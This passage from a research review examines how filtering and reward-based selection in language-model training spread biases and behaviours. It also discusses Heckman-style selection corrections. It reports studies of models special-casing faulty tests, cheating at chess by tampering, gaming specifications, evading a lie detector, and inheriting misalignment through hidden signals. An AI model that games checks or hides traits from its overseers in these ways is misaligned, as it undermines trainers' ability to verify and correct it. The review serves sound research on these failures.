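Much of the evidence concerns only the reward model. Mire, Kumar, Song and their colleagues all measured rewards without training a policy on them. Two experiments from 2026 did train policies, and both studied content that depends on who the prompt is about.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) introduced a gender bias into preference data and traced it through reward models to language models. Their prompts described a person, using names and pronouns to indicate gender, and asked which of two jobs to recommend, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. When a preference between the two recommendations went against the stereotype, the researchers changed it with some probability between 0 and 1. They then fine-tuned five neural reward models on the altered preferences. Each reward model chose between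 two candidate answers to each of 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned language models with 12 to 20 billion parameters on the chosen answers.

The resulting policies recommended the stereotypical job more often when more of the preferences had been altered. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. The policies more often suggested films that people of the named person's gender had rated higher. In a comparison condition, the reward was a weighted sum of scores for separate behaviours. One score measured whether an answer treated people differently by group, but not which group benefited. Policies trained on samples selected by this reward changed little, although the preferences used to train the reward had the same planted bias. This is good evidence that the bias reached the policies through the reward model's selections.

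Demir and colleagues studied a bias they had not deliberately introduced. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on conversations that never referred to people. The resulting model was unhelpful, but its answers barely varied with race or gender. They then trained it for 1,000 steps of GRPO with the Skywork reward on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. Its answers became more helpful, but three language-model judges rated them as differing more between the two groups in substance and tone, and as containing more unrequested remarks about race or gender. The gap between groups also widened on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

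To check whether the content had become tailored, the researchers took responses to one version of a prompt, swapped the racial or gendered words, and scored them under the other version. Before GRPO, these responses scored about as well as those written for that version, but after GRPO they scored lower. However, the trained model looked less biased than the starting model on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the change.

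Another training run scored each answer under both versions of the prompt, with words swapped where necessary, and used the average as the reward. An answer that scored well only for its own group therefore received a lower reward. This kept the two sets of answers closer together, with a similar gain in general reward, which supports the view that the tailoring bonus caused some of the drift. The bonus can't be the only cause, because none of the countermeasures fully prevented bias from growing. Under one of them, a penalty on differences in word probabilities, the model told a white user that race had no bearing on saving money but directed a Black user to Black-led banks and churches.

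There is a simple mathematical reason to expect transfer. Many developers maximise expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point π₀. At the optimum, any two answers to the same prompt satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

A bonus that applies equally to every answer to a prompt cancels out here too, but a bonus for one kind of answer raises the odds of that kind. A bonus of 0.15 multiplies those odds by 4.5 when β = 0.1, but by only 1.16 when β = 1. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this kind of training, reward models with fairness constraints lead to fairer policies than unconstrained ones. However, its constraints require a reward model to agree with human preferences to about the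 same degree for each group, and a model could meet them while still favouring different content for each.

The best argument against expecting transfer is that selection requires variation. Gaebler and colleagues found that repeated samples from a model often differed little, so they instructed it to write one answer for each job. This gave the trait its maximum variance, 0.25. If a policy without this instruction recommends the same job in 98% of its answers, the variance is about 0.02, and the same gap in acceptance rates has less than a tenth of the effect. The dialect penalty may also have little effect, since selection can't move a policy away from AAL if the policy never writes in it.

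Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, used tweets in each dialect to test which personality traits Llama 3 8B associated with the writer before and after training. They trained the model by several methods, one of which used a reward model that Mire and colleagues had found to favour mainstream replies to AAL prompts. The overall pattern of associations hardly changed under any method. The study did not measure how often the trained model replied in AAL, so it leaves open whether the reward model's dialect penalty had affected the trained model's replies.

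## What a filter on final answers leaves in the reasoning

Automatic checks usually test only the final answer, but training then raises the probability of every token in an accepted output, including the reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If a model did the same, the check would accept its solution and the model would learn to cross out sixes.

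As with any trait, how common a line of reasoning is after filtering depends on how often outputs that use it pass. Suppose half of a policy's solutions to four-option questions use careful reasoning and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are bluffs that pass 25% of the time by luck. Filtering reduces the share of bluffs from 50% to 22%. It removes bad reasoning only when that reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A plain answer check also discards the rejected solutions, which can help a trainer locate faulty steps.

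### A cheater trained on honest solutions

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to cheat from samples in which every final answer is honest. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given short programming problems, each with several test cases in the prompt, one of them wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means recognising those inputs and returning the wrong value. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, it special-cased in 28% of its solutions.

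The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, used a language model to judge which ones cheated, and randomly kept one honest solution for each problem that had any. They checked the set by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often after training than before. Cheating fell in the control run, which used honest solutions for training but kept the system prompt.

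The reasoning in the kept solutions suggests a cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one solution, it considered adding a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote a correct program.

An example with invented figures, chosen to match the 28% and the half, shows how honest solutions could teach cheating. Suppose 60% of solutions written with the system prompt discuss the tests. Of these, 40% cheat, compared with 10% of the rest, so 28% cheat overall. After the filter removes the cheating solutions, exactly half of those left discuss the tests. Now suppose training makes the model discuss the tests in 50% of its own solutions, but doesn't change how likely it is to cheat after each kind of reasoning.

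| Case | Solutions that discuss the tests | Solutions that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt removed for training | 20% → 50% | 16% → 25% |
| System prompt kept | 60% → 50% | 28% → 25% |
| Prompt removed, for a model that already discusses tests often | 80% → 50% | 34% → 25% |

The researchers got results similar to the last row when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

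Unlike the model in this example, a perfect imitator would also learn that reasoning about the tests always ends in an honest program, so it would never cheat. One reader of the post suggested that the model's predictions were firmer about which answers follow from which reasoning than about which reasoning to write, so training changed the reasoning more. Another reader expected cheating to fall eventually if training continued for much longer.

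Readers also raised objections, including that the filter might have changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems where cheating comes naturally, talking about cheating might be the most dishonest thing a model could do on those that remained. Azarbal replied that with ten attempts, even problems that often led to cheating usually supplied an honest solution. This answers most of the objection, because a model that cheats half the time on a problem will almost always make at least one honest attempt in ten. At a cheating rate of 90%, though, all ten attempts will be dishonest about a third of the time.

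A more serious gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the programs with the reasoning deleted. Several readers asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Without it, the reasoning is only the likely cause.

The post also reports that training on the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all contained cheating. This comparison is weak because, as one reader pointed out, the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to.

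Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this setting and in a multiple-choice version of it, which needed no judge. They thought it was almost certainly not why leading models cheated at the time. The result applies most directly to trainers who sample with one prompt and train with another, as STaR did by showing the model the answers to difficult problems only during sampling.

### Traits that a reader cannot find

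Reasoning about test cases is visible, so a trainer could filter it out. But a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that has no apparent connection with it, which is called *subliminal learning*. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt about loving owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a teacher without the system prompt had no such effect.

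Another of their experiments closely resembles rejection sampling. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model *misaligned*, meaning that it gives harmful or malicious answers even to unrelated questions. The fine-tuned model then served as the teacher and wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers kept a solution only if its final answer was correct and a language-model judge found no sign of misalignment in the text. This filter removed 56% of the solutions. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, and some of its answers recommended murder. Students of two well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

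The owl preference passed reliably only between models that started from the same parameters. Among the four OpenAI models tested, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 transmitted preferences to each other, and they reportedly share a starting point. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. These results suggest that the lists don't contain a hidden reference to owls, since other models should have been able to learn from one.

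A theorem in the same paper explains why the starting point matters. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let both start from the same parameters, and let the teacher take a small step in a direction d that lowers some loss, such as a loss for failing to prefer owls. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs on any inputs change in proportion to Jd. The student's first step towards those outputs is then proportional to JᵀJd, and

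$$d\cdot J^{\top}J\,d=\lVert Jd\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's step therefore also lowers the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the inputs were. If the two models start from different parameters, they have different matrices J, and the product can have either sign. The theorem covers a single small step and does not give the size of the effect.

When a policy trains on its own samples, the generator and student have identical parameters and therefore the same traits, so the student has nothing new to learn from the generator beyond what the filter selects. Hidden transfer becomes possible when the two differ, for example because the generator had a system prompt or because the samples are used to train an earlier checkpoint. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 was trained from an earlier checkpoint in this way.

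### How robust is subliminal learning?

Independent researchers have reproduced the effect, but its strength varies greatly between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma3-4B, and hardly at all in Ministral-8B. In Qwen, about 78% of answers expressed a preference for Donald Trump, compared with about 0.06% in the control. Yet students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers written by a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance.

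In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tied the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

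These results suggest that the effect is fragile, but they don't show that it requires LoRA. Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not assume LoRA, and they found a similar effect in a small network that recognises digits. Still, most evidence from open language models comes from LoRA training, so trainers who update all the weights have less reason for concern.

Under favourable conditions, a teacher model can pass a skill, as well as simple preferences, to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. Training on these answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when both models' adapters changed only the attention layers. A student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

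They also induced a teacher model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, and had it generate number lists. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In that experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. These probabilities carry more information than the sampled text, which is all that rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally uses. In another test, students trained on probabilities partly learned to predict the outputs of a random neural network, while students trained on sampled text failed to.

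Students can also pick up something cruder than the teacher's attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students trained on numbers came to represent images as closer to the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 cases. Two traits were tested with different teacher attitudes, and for both, this shift occurred even when the teacher hated the trait, although students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite.

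To tell whether a trait is readable or hidden, a researcher can train an unrelated model on the same samples. That model should pick up a trait carried by the meaning of the text, but usually won't pick up a hidden one. The test is imperfect, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. In the experiment with honest solutions, removing the system prompt increased cheating relative to the control in every model tested. Azarbal and colleagues concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, though it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions.

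A trainer can delete or rewrite readable reasoning, but no filter based on content will reliably catch a hidden trait. It is safer to check where the samples came from or to measure the trait in the student model.

### Unnecessary steps that pass the check

An answer-based reward can also strengthen a habit that is useful on some prompts and pointless on others. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without that cue.

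| Cue added to the factual questions | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web-index entry | +19.9 points | +39.2 points |
| A request to put the final answer between tags | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | +7.7 points | +20.1 points |

In models trained without cues, the same additions changed the search rate by less than two points.

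With the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems instead of 0.9%, but its accuracy was 83.0% instead of 84.4%, so accuracy alone would barely show the change in behavior. The model could search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. An answer check would accept such a solution, and training on it would strengthen the habit of searching. During training, the label had appeared alongside a successful strategy, as had the hints in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

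Adding cues that suggested code to the mathematics problems had little effect on the model's use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The Price equation suggests a reason. If calling Python rarely changes whether an answer passes, Python calls barely covary with acceptance, so there is little selection on those calls for a cue to become linked to.

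The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code cues on the factual questions, which the model did learn, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The strongest shortcuts therefore probably built on associations the model already had, such as between a web index and searching.

Checking the steps removed the habit of making extra searches. A small language model judged whether each tool call was needed, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. Extra searches fell to 0.3 points or less for all three cues, and accuracy on mathematics generally stayed the same or improved. This method works only for faults that the judge can detect in a step.

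### When a common error becomes the answer key

Sometimes the trainer has no correct answers to check against. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers each new question many times, and the trainer treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. If a mistaken line of reasoning produces the most common answer, training reinforces the mistake.

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 answers per question. Very frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of medium frequency could be either, and they were a major source of false rewards.

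GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the winning answer appears in a share s of the samples, each of those samples gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

When an answer wins with 8 of 64 samples, each of those samples gets a weight of 2.65, compared with 0.38 when an answer wins with 56. The total positive weight is about 21 in both cases, so a doubtful vote influences training as much as a near-unanimous one. With a fixed weight of +1 per sample, the doubtful vote would have a seventh of the influence. Removing the normalisation raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 15.8% to 20.6% on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500, an easier set.

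The full method also drops answers of medium frequency, then fine-tunes the model on its own samples that agree with a new majority vote. It raised the same model's average over three benchmarks to 52.9%, compared with 45.9% for the ordinary version and 23.0% before training. Most of the seven-point gain over the ordinary version came from the final round of fine-tuning, but in a Llama model most of the gain came from dropping the medium-frequency answers.

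These gains are large because the majority answer was often right. When most samples for a question share an error, the method cannot correct it, and the last stage would train the model to repeat it. The average benchmark score can rise while the model becomes more consistently wrong on such questions.

### Selection or imitation of one's own outputs?

In the experiments so far, changes in the model are attributed to what passed the filter. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, checked this by removing the filter. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways, producing 108 models. They then applied seven methods of *consistency training*, which teaches a model to agree with itself. Some of these methods generate several answers and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, or the one another model ranks highest. Others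 have the model revise its own answer, or train it to respond the same way to differently worded prompts.

The effect depended on the misbehaviour. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks improved in 63% of runs, and broadly misaligned models improved in 72%. Sycophantic models, which here means models that confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic, improved in only 25%. Models trained to rely on irrelevant features of restaurant reviews got better about as often as they got worse.

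If selection caused these changes, the rate of misbehaviour should have differed between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of k answers increases misbehaviour if it becomes more common as the score rises, and reduces it if it becomes less common. In most of their experiments, the rate of misbehaviour varied by less than ten percentage points across the range of scores, but training could change it by much more. In one model that exploited flaws in its tasks, training on a single generated answer per prompt, without selection, reduced misbehaviour by 17 to 22 points under two of the methods.

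In another control, they trained models on answers produced by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring or selection. This reduced exploitation of flaws by 7.1 points on average and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). By comparison, sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when they chose the model's most probable answer and by 7.8 when they asked the model to revise its answer. Imitation alone can therefore explain much of the improvement, while the scoring and revising steps seem to have increased sycophancy. The evidence that selection in particular increases sycophancy is weaker, because revising an answer is not selection.

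Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to exploit flaws varied widely. Taking the most probable token at each step may remove a misbehaviour that takes many forms, because no single form is likely enough to be chosen. The increase in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was close to zero.

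### A sieve or a reinforcer

Researchers interpret these results in two ways. In the first, selection filters outputs, and the trained policy produces the accepted kind more often. In the second, training strengthens the internal computation that produced an accepted output. Turner has argued for the second view since 2022 and, in the post on honest solutions, took the result as support for it. On this view, training on an honest program that the model wrote after considering cheating also strengthens its tendency to consider cheating.

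Cheating rose even though the accepted answers were all honest, so selection on final answers alone can't explain the result. Selection on whole outputs still might, because it would also have let through the reasoning about tests. A reader's comment, *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, separates the claim that the reasoning a model writes affects how it generalises from the claim that what caused the model to write it does. The comment argues that the experiment tests only the first claim, and that training favours whatever makes the tokens easiest to produce, which need not be the computation that originally produced them.

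A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), tested the reverse change of prompt. The researchers sampled outputs with one prompt and trained on them with another that was more permissive of misbehaviour. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each task, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on a measure that was easy to game. When they sampled and trained with the same prompt, gaming increased, even if that prompt discouraged it. When the training prompt encouraged gaming more than the sampling prompt did, gaming fell below its original level.

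In another experiment, they trained a Llama model with a reward that favoured lies which a weak lie detector missed. With the same reward function, sampling with a neutral prompt but training as if the user had asked for lies gave better results than ordinary training when the researchers scored every deceptive answer as zero. The method has drawbacks, including some loss of instruction-following ability. With a more accurate detector, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while the altered prompts reduced it only to 6.0%.

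Filtering alone cannot explain this result. It lets us predict which outputs will become more common after the training prompt, but not how the model will behave when nobody asks it to lie. That depends on whether training changes the model's general tendencies or only its response to the request. Similarly, the goblin habit stayed confined to some system prompts but spread from others. Subliminal learning is a clearer case. A student model can imitate number lists perfectly without any preference for owls, but its preference changes anyway because the same parameters produce both the lists and the preference.

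Neither result shows that the reason behind an output matters apart from its text. An imitation step depends only on the prompt, the text and the student's current parameters, so a student would learn the same thing from two teachers who wrote identical text for different reasons. In subliminal learning, the teachers' texts differ, though in ways that people cannot interpret.

When a policy trains on its own samples, the parameters that produced those samples are the same ones that training will change. Two policies could write the same honest program through different internal computations, and the same training step could then affect them differently. A direct test would take two models that behave alike but compute their answers differently, and train both on the same fixed set of samples. If they then behaved differently on new prompts, the cause would have to be in the models rather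 than the samples. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

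## Heckman's selection model and where it applies

James Heckman designed his correction for analysts who can't see the cases missing from a non-random sample. A trainer can usually see those cases, so the correction suits only some parts of a training pipeline.

### The missing regressor

The model has an *outcome equation* for the quantity of interest, such as the hourly wage y that employers would offer a person, and a *selection equation* for whether that wage appears in the data:

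$$y=x^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{observed only if}\quad z^{\top}\gamma+u>0$$

Here x holds recorded characteristics that affect the wage, such as schooling, and z holds those that affect whether the person works. The errors ε and u stand for everything the economist can't see. The model assumes that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that their standard deviations are σ and 1. If ρ is positive, people with unusually good offers for their schooling are also unusually likely to work. The average wage among workers is then

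$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,z,\text{works}]=x^{\top}\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(z^{\top}\gamma),\qquad \lambda(v)=\frac{\phi(v)}{\Phi(v)}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. The function λ, the *inverse Mills ratio*, is the average of u among the people who work. It equals 1.755 in a group where 10% work, the same figure as for the top 10% of rewards. It falls to 0.80 where half of the group works and 0.20 where 90% do.

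Suppose ρσ is 5 an hour, and 90% of graduates work but only 50% of non-graduates do. Recorded wages then exceed average offers by 1 for graduates and by 4 for non-graduates. If graduates' offers are on average 10 higher, the gap in recorded wages is only 7.

Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted in 2013) treats selection bias as an ordinary case of an omitted variable. A regression of wages on schooling among workers is biased because it leaves out λ, so the economist estimates λ and includes it. The first step is to fit a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) to everyone, with or without a job, to predict who works. The economist uses this model to calculate λ for each worker, then regresses wages on schooling and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and a value near zero suggests that selection caused little bias.

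*Endogenous Sample Selection*, a textbook chapter, runs the two-step procedure on 1,000 simulated cases, of which 504 have an observed outcome. The estimated slope is 1.96 and the estimated intercept is 0.02, close to the true values of 2 and 0. Since x does not affect selection here, plain least squares would also have found roughly the right slope. But it would have put the intercept at about 0.28, because the observed cases have higher errors than average.

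### Something that changes only selection

The correction works best with an *exclusion restriction*, a variable that affects whether a case is selected but not its outcome. In the earlier wage example, this variable was having small children, which led parents to turn down the lowest offers. An economist who knows that children don't affect offers can attribute parents' higher recorded wages entirely to selection. Without that knowledge, the economist couldn't tell from the payroll data whether the higher wages came from selection or from employers offering parents more.

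Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the exact shape of λ, which is close to a straight line. Between acceptance rates of 2% and 50%, λ falls from 2.42 to 0.80 and stays within about 0.06 of the line joining those points. If the same variables drive selection and wages, λ is almost a linear combination of variables already in the regression, so the regression can barely separate the effect of λ from theirs.

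Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, surveyed simulation studies of the method and recommended checking for this problem before choosing an estimator. When it is present, ordinary least squares on the selected cases is more robust. Giles (2012), in *Assessing Heckman's Two-Step Estimator*, quotes the survey's finding that selection bias is largest when the errors are highly correlated and most cases are missing, which is also when Heckman's estimator is particularly imprecise.

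Researchers have often used the correction anyway. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of its use in criminology, lists common mistakes, including applying it to yes-or-no outcomes. Gold labels are often yes-or-no outcomes, since an answer is right or wrong. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) describe a more cautious approach for cases without an exclusion restriction, in which the analyst sets ρ to several plausible values and reports how much the results change.

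### A filter with a complete log

A trainer who keeps the rejected outputs can measure traits such as length or dialect in them as easily as in the accepted ones. In the 1,000-answer example, a perfect Heckman correction of the 400 kept answers would show that the policy writes long answers half of the time, which the trainer can also find by counting the long answers among all 1,000.

The trainer wrote the selection rule, so they don't have to infer it as an economist must when studying why some people work. Acceptance depends only on the recorded reward and, in some cases, a random draw in the trainer's code. Among outputs with the same reward, acceptance therefore gives no further information about quality, and the correlation ρ that Heckman's method estimates is zero.

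*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the general conditions for estimating outcomes from selectively labelled cases without modelling hidden errors. Selection must be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of a label. The first condition fails if decision-makers use "soft information", such as interviews, that is not recorded. It also fails if a trainer deletes odd-looking examples by hand. A strict reward threshold meets the first condition but not the second, because outputs below it have no chance of acceptance.

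Even an exact correction would recover a distribution the trainer doesn't want. Heckman's method estimates a property of the whole population, which here is the policy's unfiltered output. Inverse probability weighting, which weights each kept answer by the inverse of its acceptance probability, has the same target. In the example, both would lead back to answers that are 50% long and 40% good. The trainer filtered the answers to raise the share of good ones, and would prefer something like 50% long and 70% good, which describes neither the original answers nor the kept ones. When the log is complete, the trainer already has the unfiltered distribution, and the standard correction doesn't determine which distribution the policy should learn instead.

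This argument covers any trait that a trainer can measure on every output. It often doesn't cover gold quality, because only people can judge that and they see only some outputs.

### Users who choose whether to rate

Most chatbot users never rate the answers they get, and those who do are not typical. Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic produce 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Perhaps 400 users were satisfied, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users left a rating. Or perhaps 800 were satisfied, but only 5% of them left a rating, while 30% of the dissatisfied users did. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, and more conversations with the same pattern wouldn't show which is right.

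In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem with answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They sorted the questions into 18 topics and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The true share of good answers was 62.5%, but only 26% of the ratings were positive. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its topic's response rate raised the estimate to 38%. The estimate was still too low because dissatisfied users were also more likely to respond within topics.

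Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding assumptions about how users behave. Their statistical model assumed a typical response rate of 7% for satisfied users and about 2.5 times that for dissatisfied users, and it estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But 7% was also the average baseline rate in the simulation, so the test favored the model. When they removed the difference in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same model was off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting was nearly exact. They suggest that operators can read the necessary figures from any feedback channel, but a dashboard shows how many ratings of each kind arrive, and that ratio depends on quality as well as on users' willingness to respond.

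Heckman's exclusion restriction is useful here because a company can create one by showing a prominent request for a rating to a random half of its users. In the account with 800 satisfied users, the request might raise response rates to 25% among satisfied users and 45% among dissatisfied ones, bringing in 200 thumbs up and 90 thumbs down. The share of positive ratings would rise from 40% to 69%, which would suggest that many of the silent users were satisfied. The request must not change what people think of the answer, so an irritating pop-up would spoil the experiment.

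Users can also be more willing to rate some kinds of answer than others, which teaches a reward model trained on their ratings to prefer traits unrelated to quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in production, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give ratings at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. The developers did not use these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they kept them as additional scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling, so the biases can still enter the selected sample.

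Passive signals such as copying an answer are more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users often copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden variables, satisfaction and readiness to act, and train a separate network to estimate each. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the hidden states are correct. But a 10% copy rate could mean that 50% of users were satisfied and 20% of those acted, or that 20% were satisfied and 50% of those acted. Both networks receive the same text, so no outside information separates the two quantities, much as in Heckman's model without an exclusion restriction.

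### Auditing only the best outputs

Expert grading is expensive, so a trainer may send only the highest-scoring outputs to experts. This makes the reward look worse than it is. Suppose that reward and gold quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6 across all outputs, and experts grade only the top 10% by reward. If k is the standard deviation of reward among the graded outputs as a fraction of its original value, the correlation among them is

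$$\rho'=\frac{\rho\,k}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2k^2}}$$

Among the top 10% of samples, the reward has about 17% of its original variance, so k is 0.41 and the correlation falls to 0.29. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. For example, admissions tests predict grades poorly among students who were admitted for their high test scores. A trainer who overlooked the effect might discard a useful reward model.

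Across all outputs, quality rises by 0.6 standard deviations for each standard deviation of reward. The regression slope is the same among the top 10%, because selecting on reward doesn't change the average quality of outputs with a given reward. The trainer also knows the spread of rewards before selection, so they can solve the formula for ρ and recover the original 0.6.

Both results require the relationship to be linear over the whole range, which can't be confirmed from the graded outputs. In Yu, Wu and Block's best-of-n experiment, for example, accuracy first rose with stronger selection and then fell. In such a case, an auditor who checked only the most extreme outputs could conclude that a higher reward always means lower quality. The audit would also miss the correct but tentative answers that Fein and colleagues found reward models tend to score too low.

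Grading a random sample avoids the assumption and estimates the policy's average quality far more efficiently. Suppose that experts grade 400 outputs from the top 10% by reward, and the trainer fits a line to the grades and extends it down to the policy's average reward. The rewards in the sample are close together, so the slope has a standard error of about 0.10. The average reward is 1.755 standard deviations below the sample's centre, so the estimate of average quality has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the relationship were exactly linear, grading 33 random outputs would give an equally precise estimate. Grading 400 random outputs would reduce the standard error to 0.05.

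Experts can still spend most of their time on the top outputs, as long as every output has a known, positive chance of being audited. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing which pairs of answers people should compare. By randomising part of the choice, a developer can guarantee that every pair has a chance of being selected.

### Bounds for missing labels

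If a random audit is no longer possible, for instance because the experts' contract has ended, the trainer can still calculate a range for the share of good answers. In the 1,000-answer example, suppose that experts graded the 400 kept answers and found 280 good ones, but nobody graded the 600 rejects. The share of good answers among all 1,000 would be 28% if every reject were bad and 88% if every reject were good. The trainer can't narrow this range without further assumptions.

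*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes this approach, which Manski introduced in 1989. The range is always as wide as the share of missing outcomes, here 60 points, and collecting more data with the same gaps doesn't narrow it. The common alternative, assuming that the missing labels resemble the observed ones, gives 70% in the example, far above the true 40%.

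An assumption between these extremes is that the filter is no worse than chance. The rejects are then good no more often than the kept answers, and the upper limit falls from 88% to 70%. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, and recommends showing how each added assumption narrows the range. By comparison, grading 50 randomly chosen rejects would typically narrow the range to between 33% and 47%, with 95% confidence.

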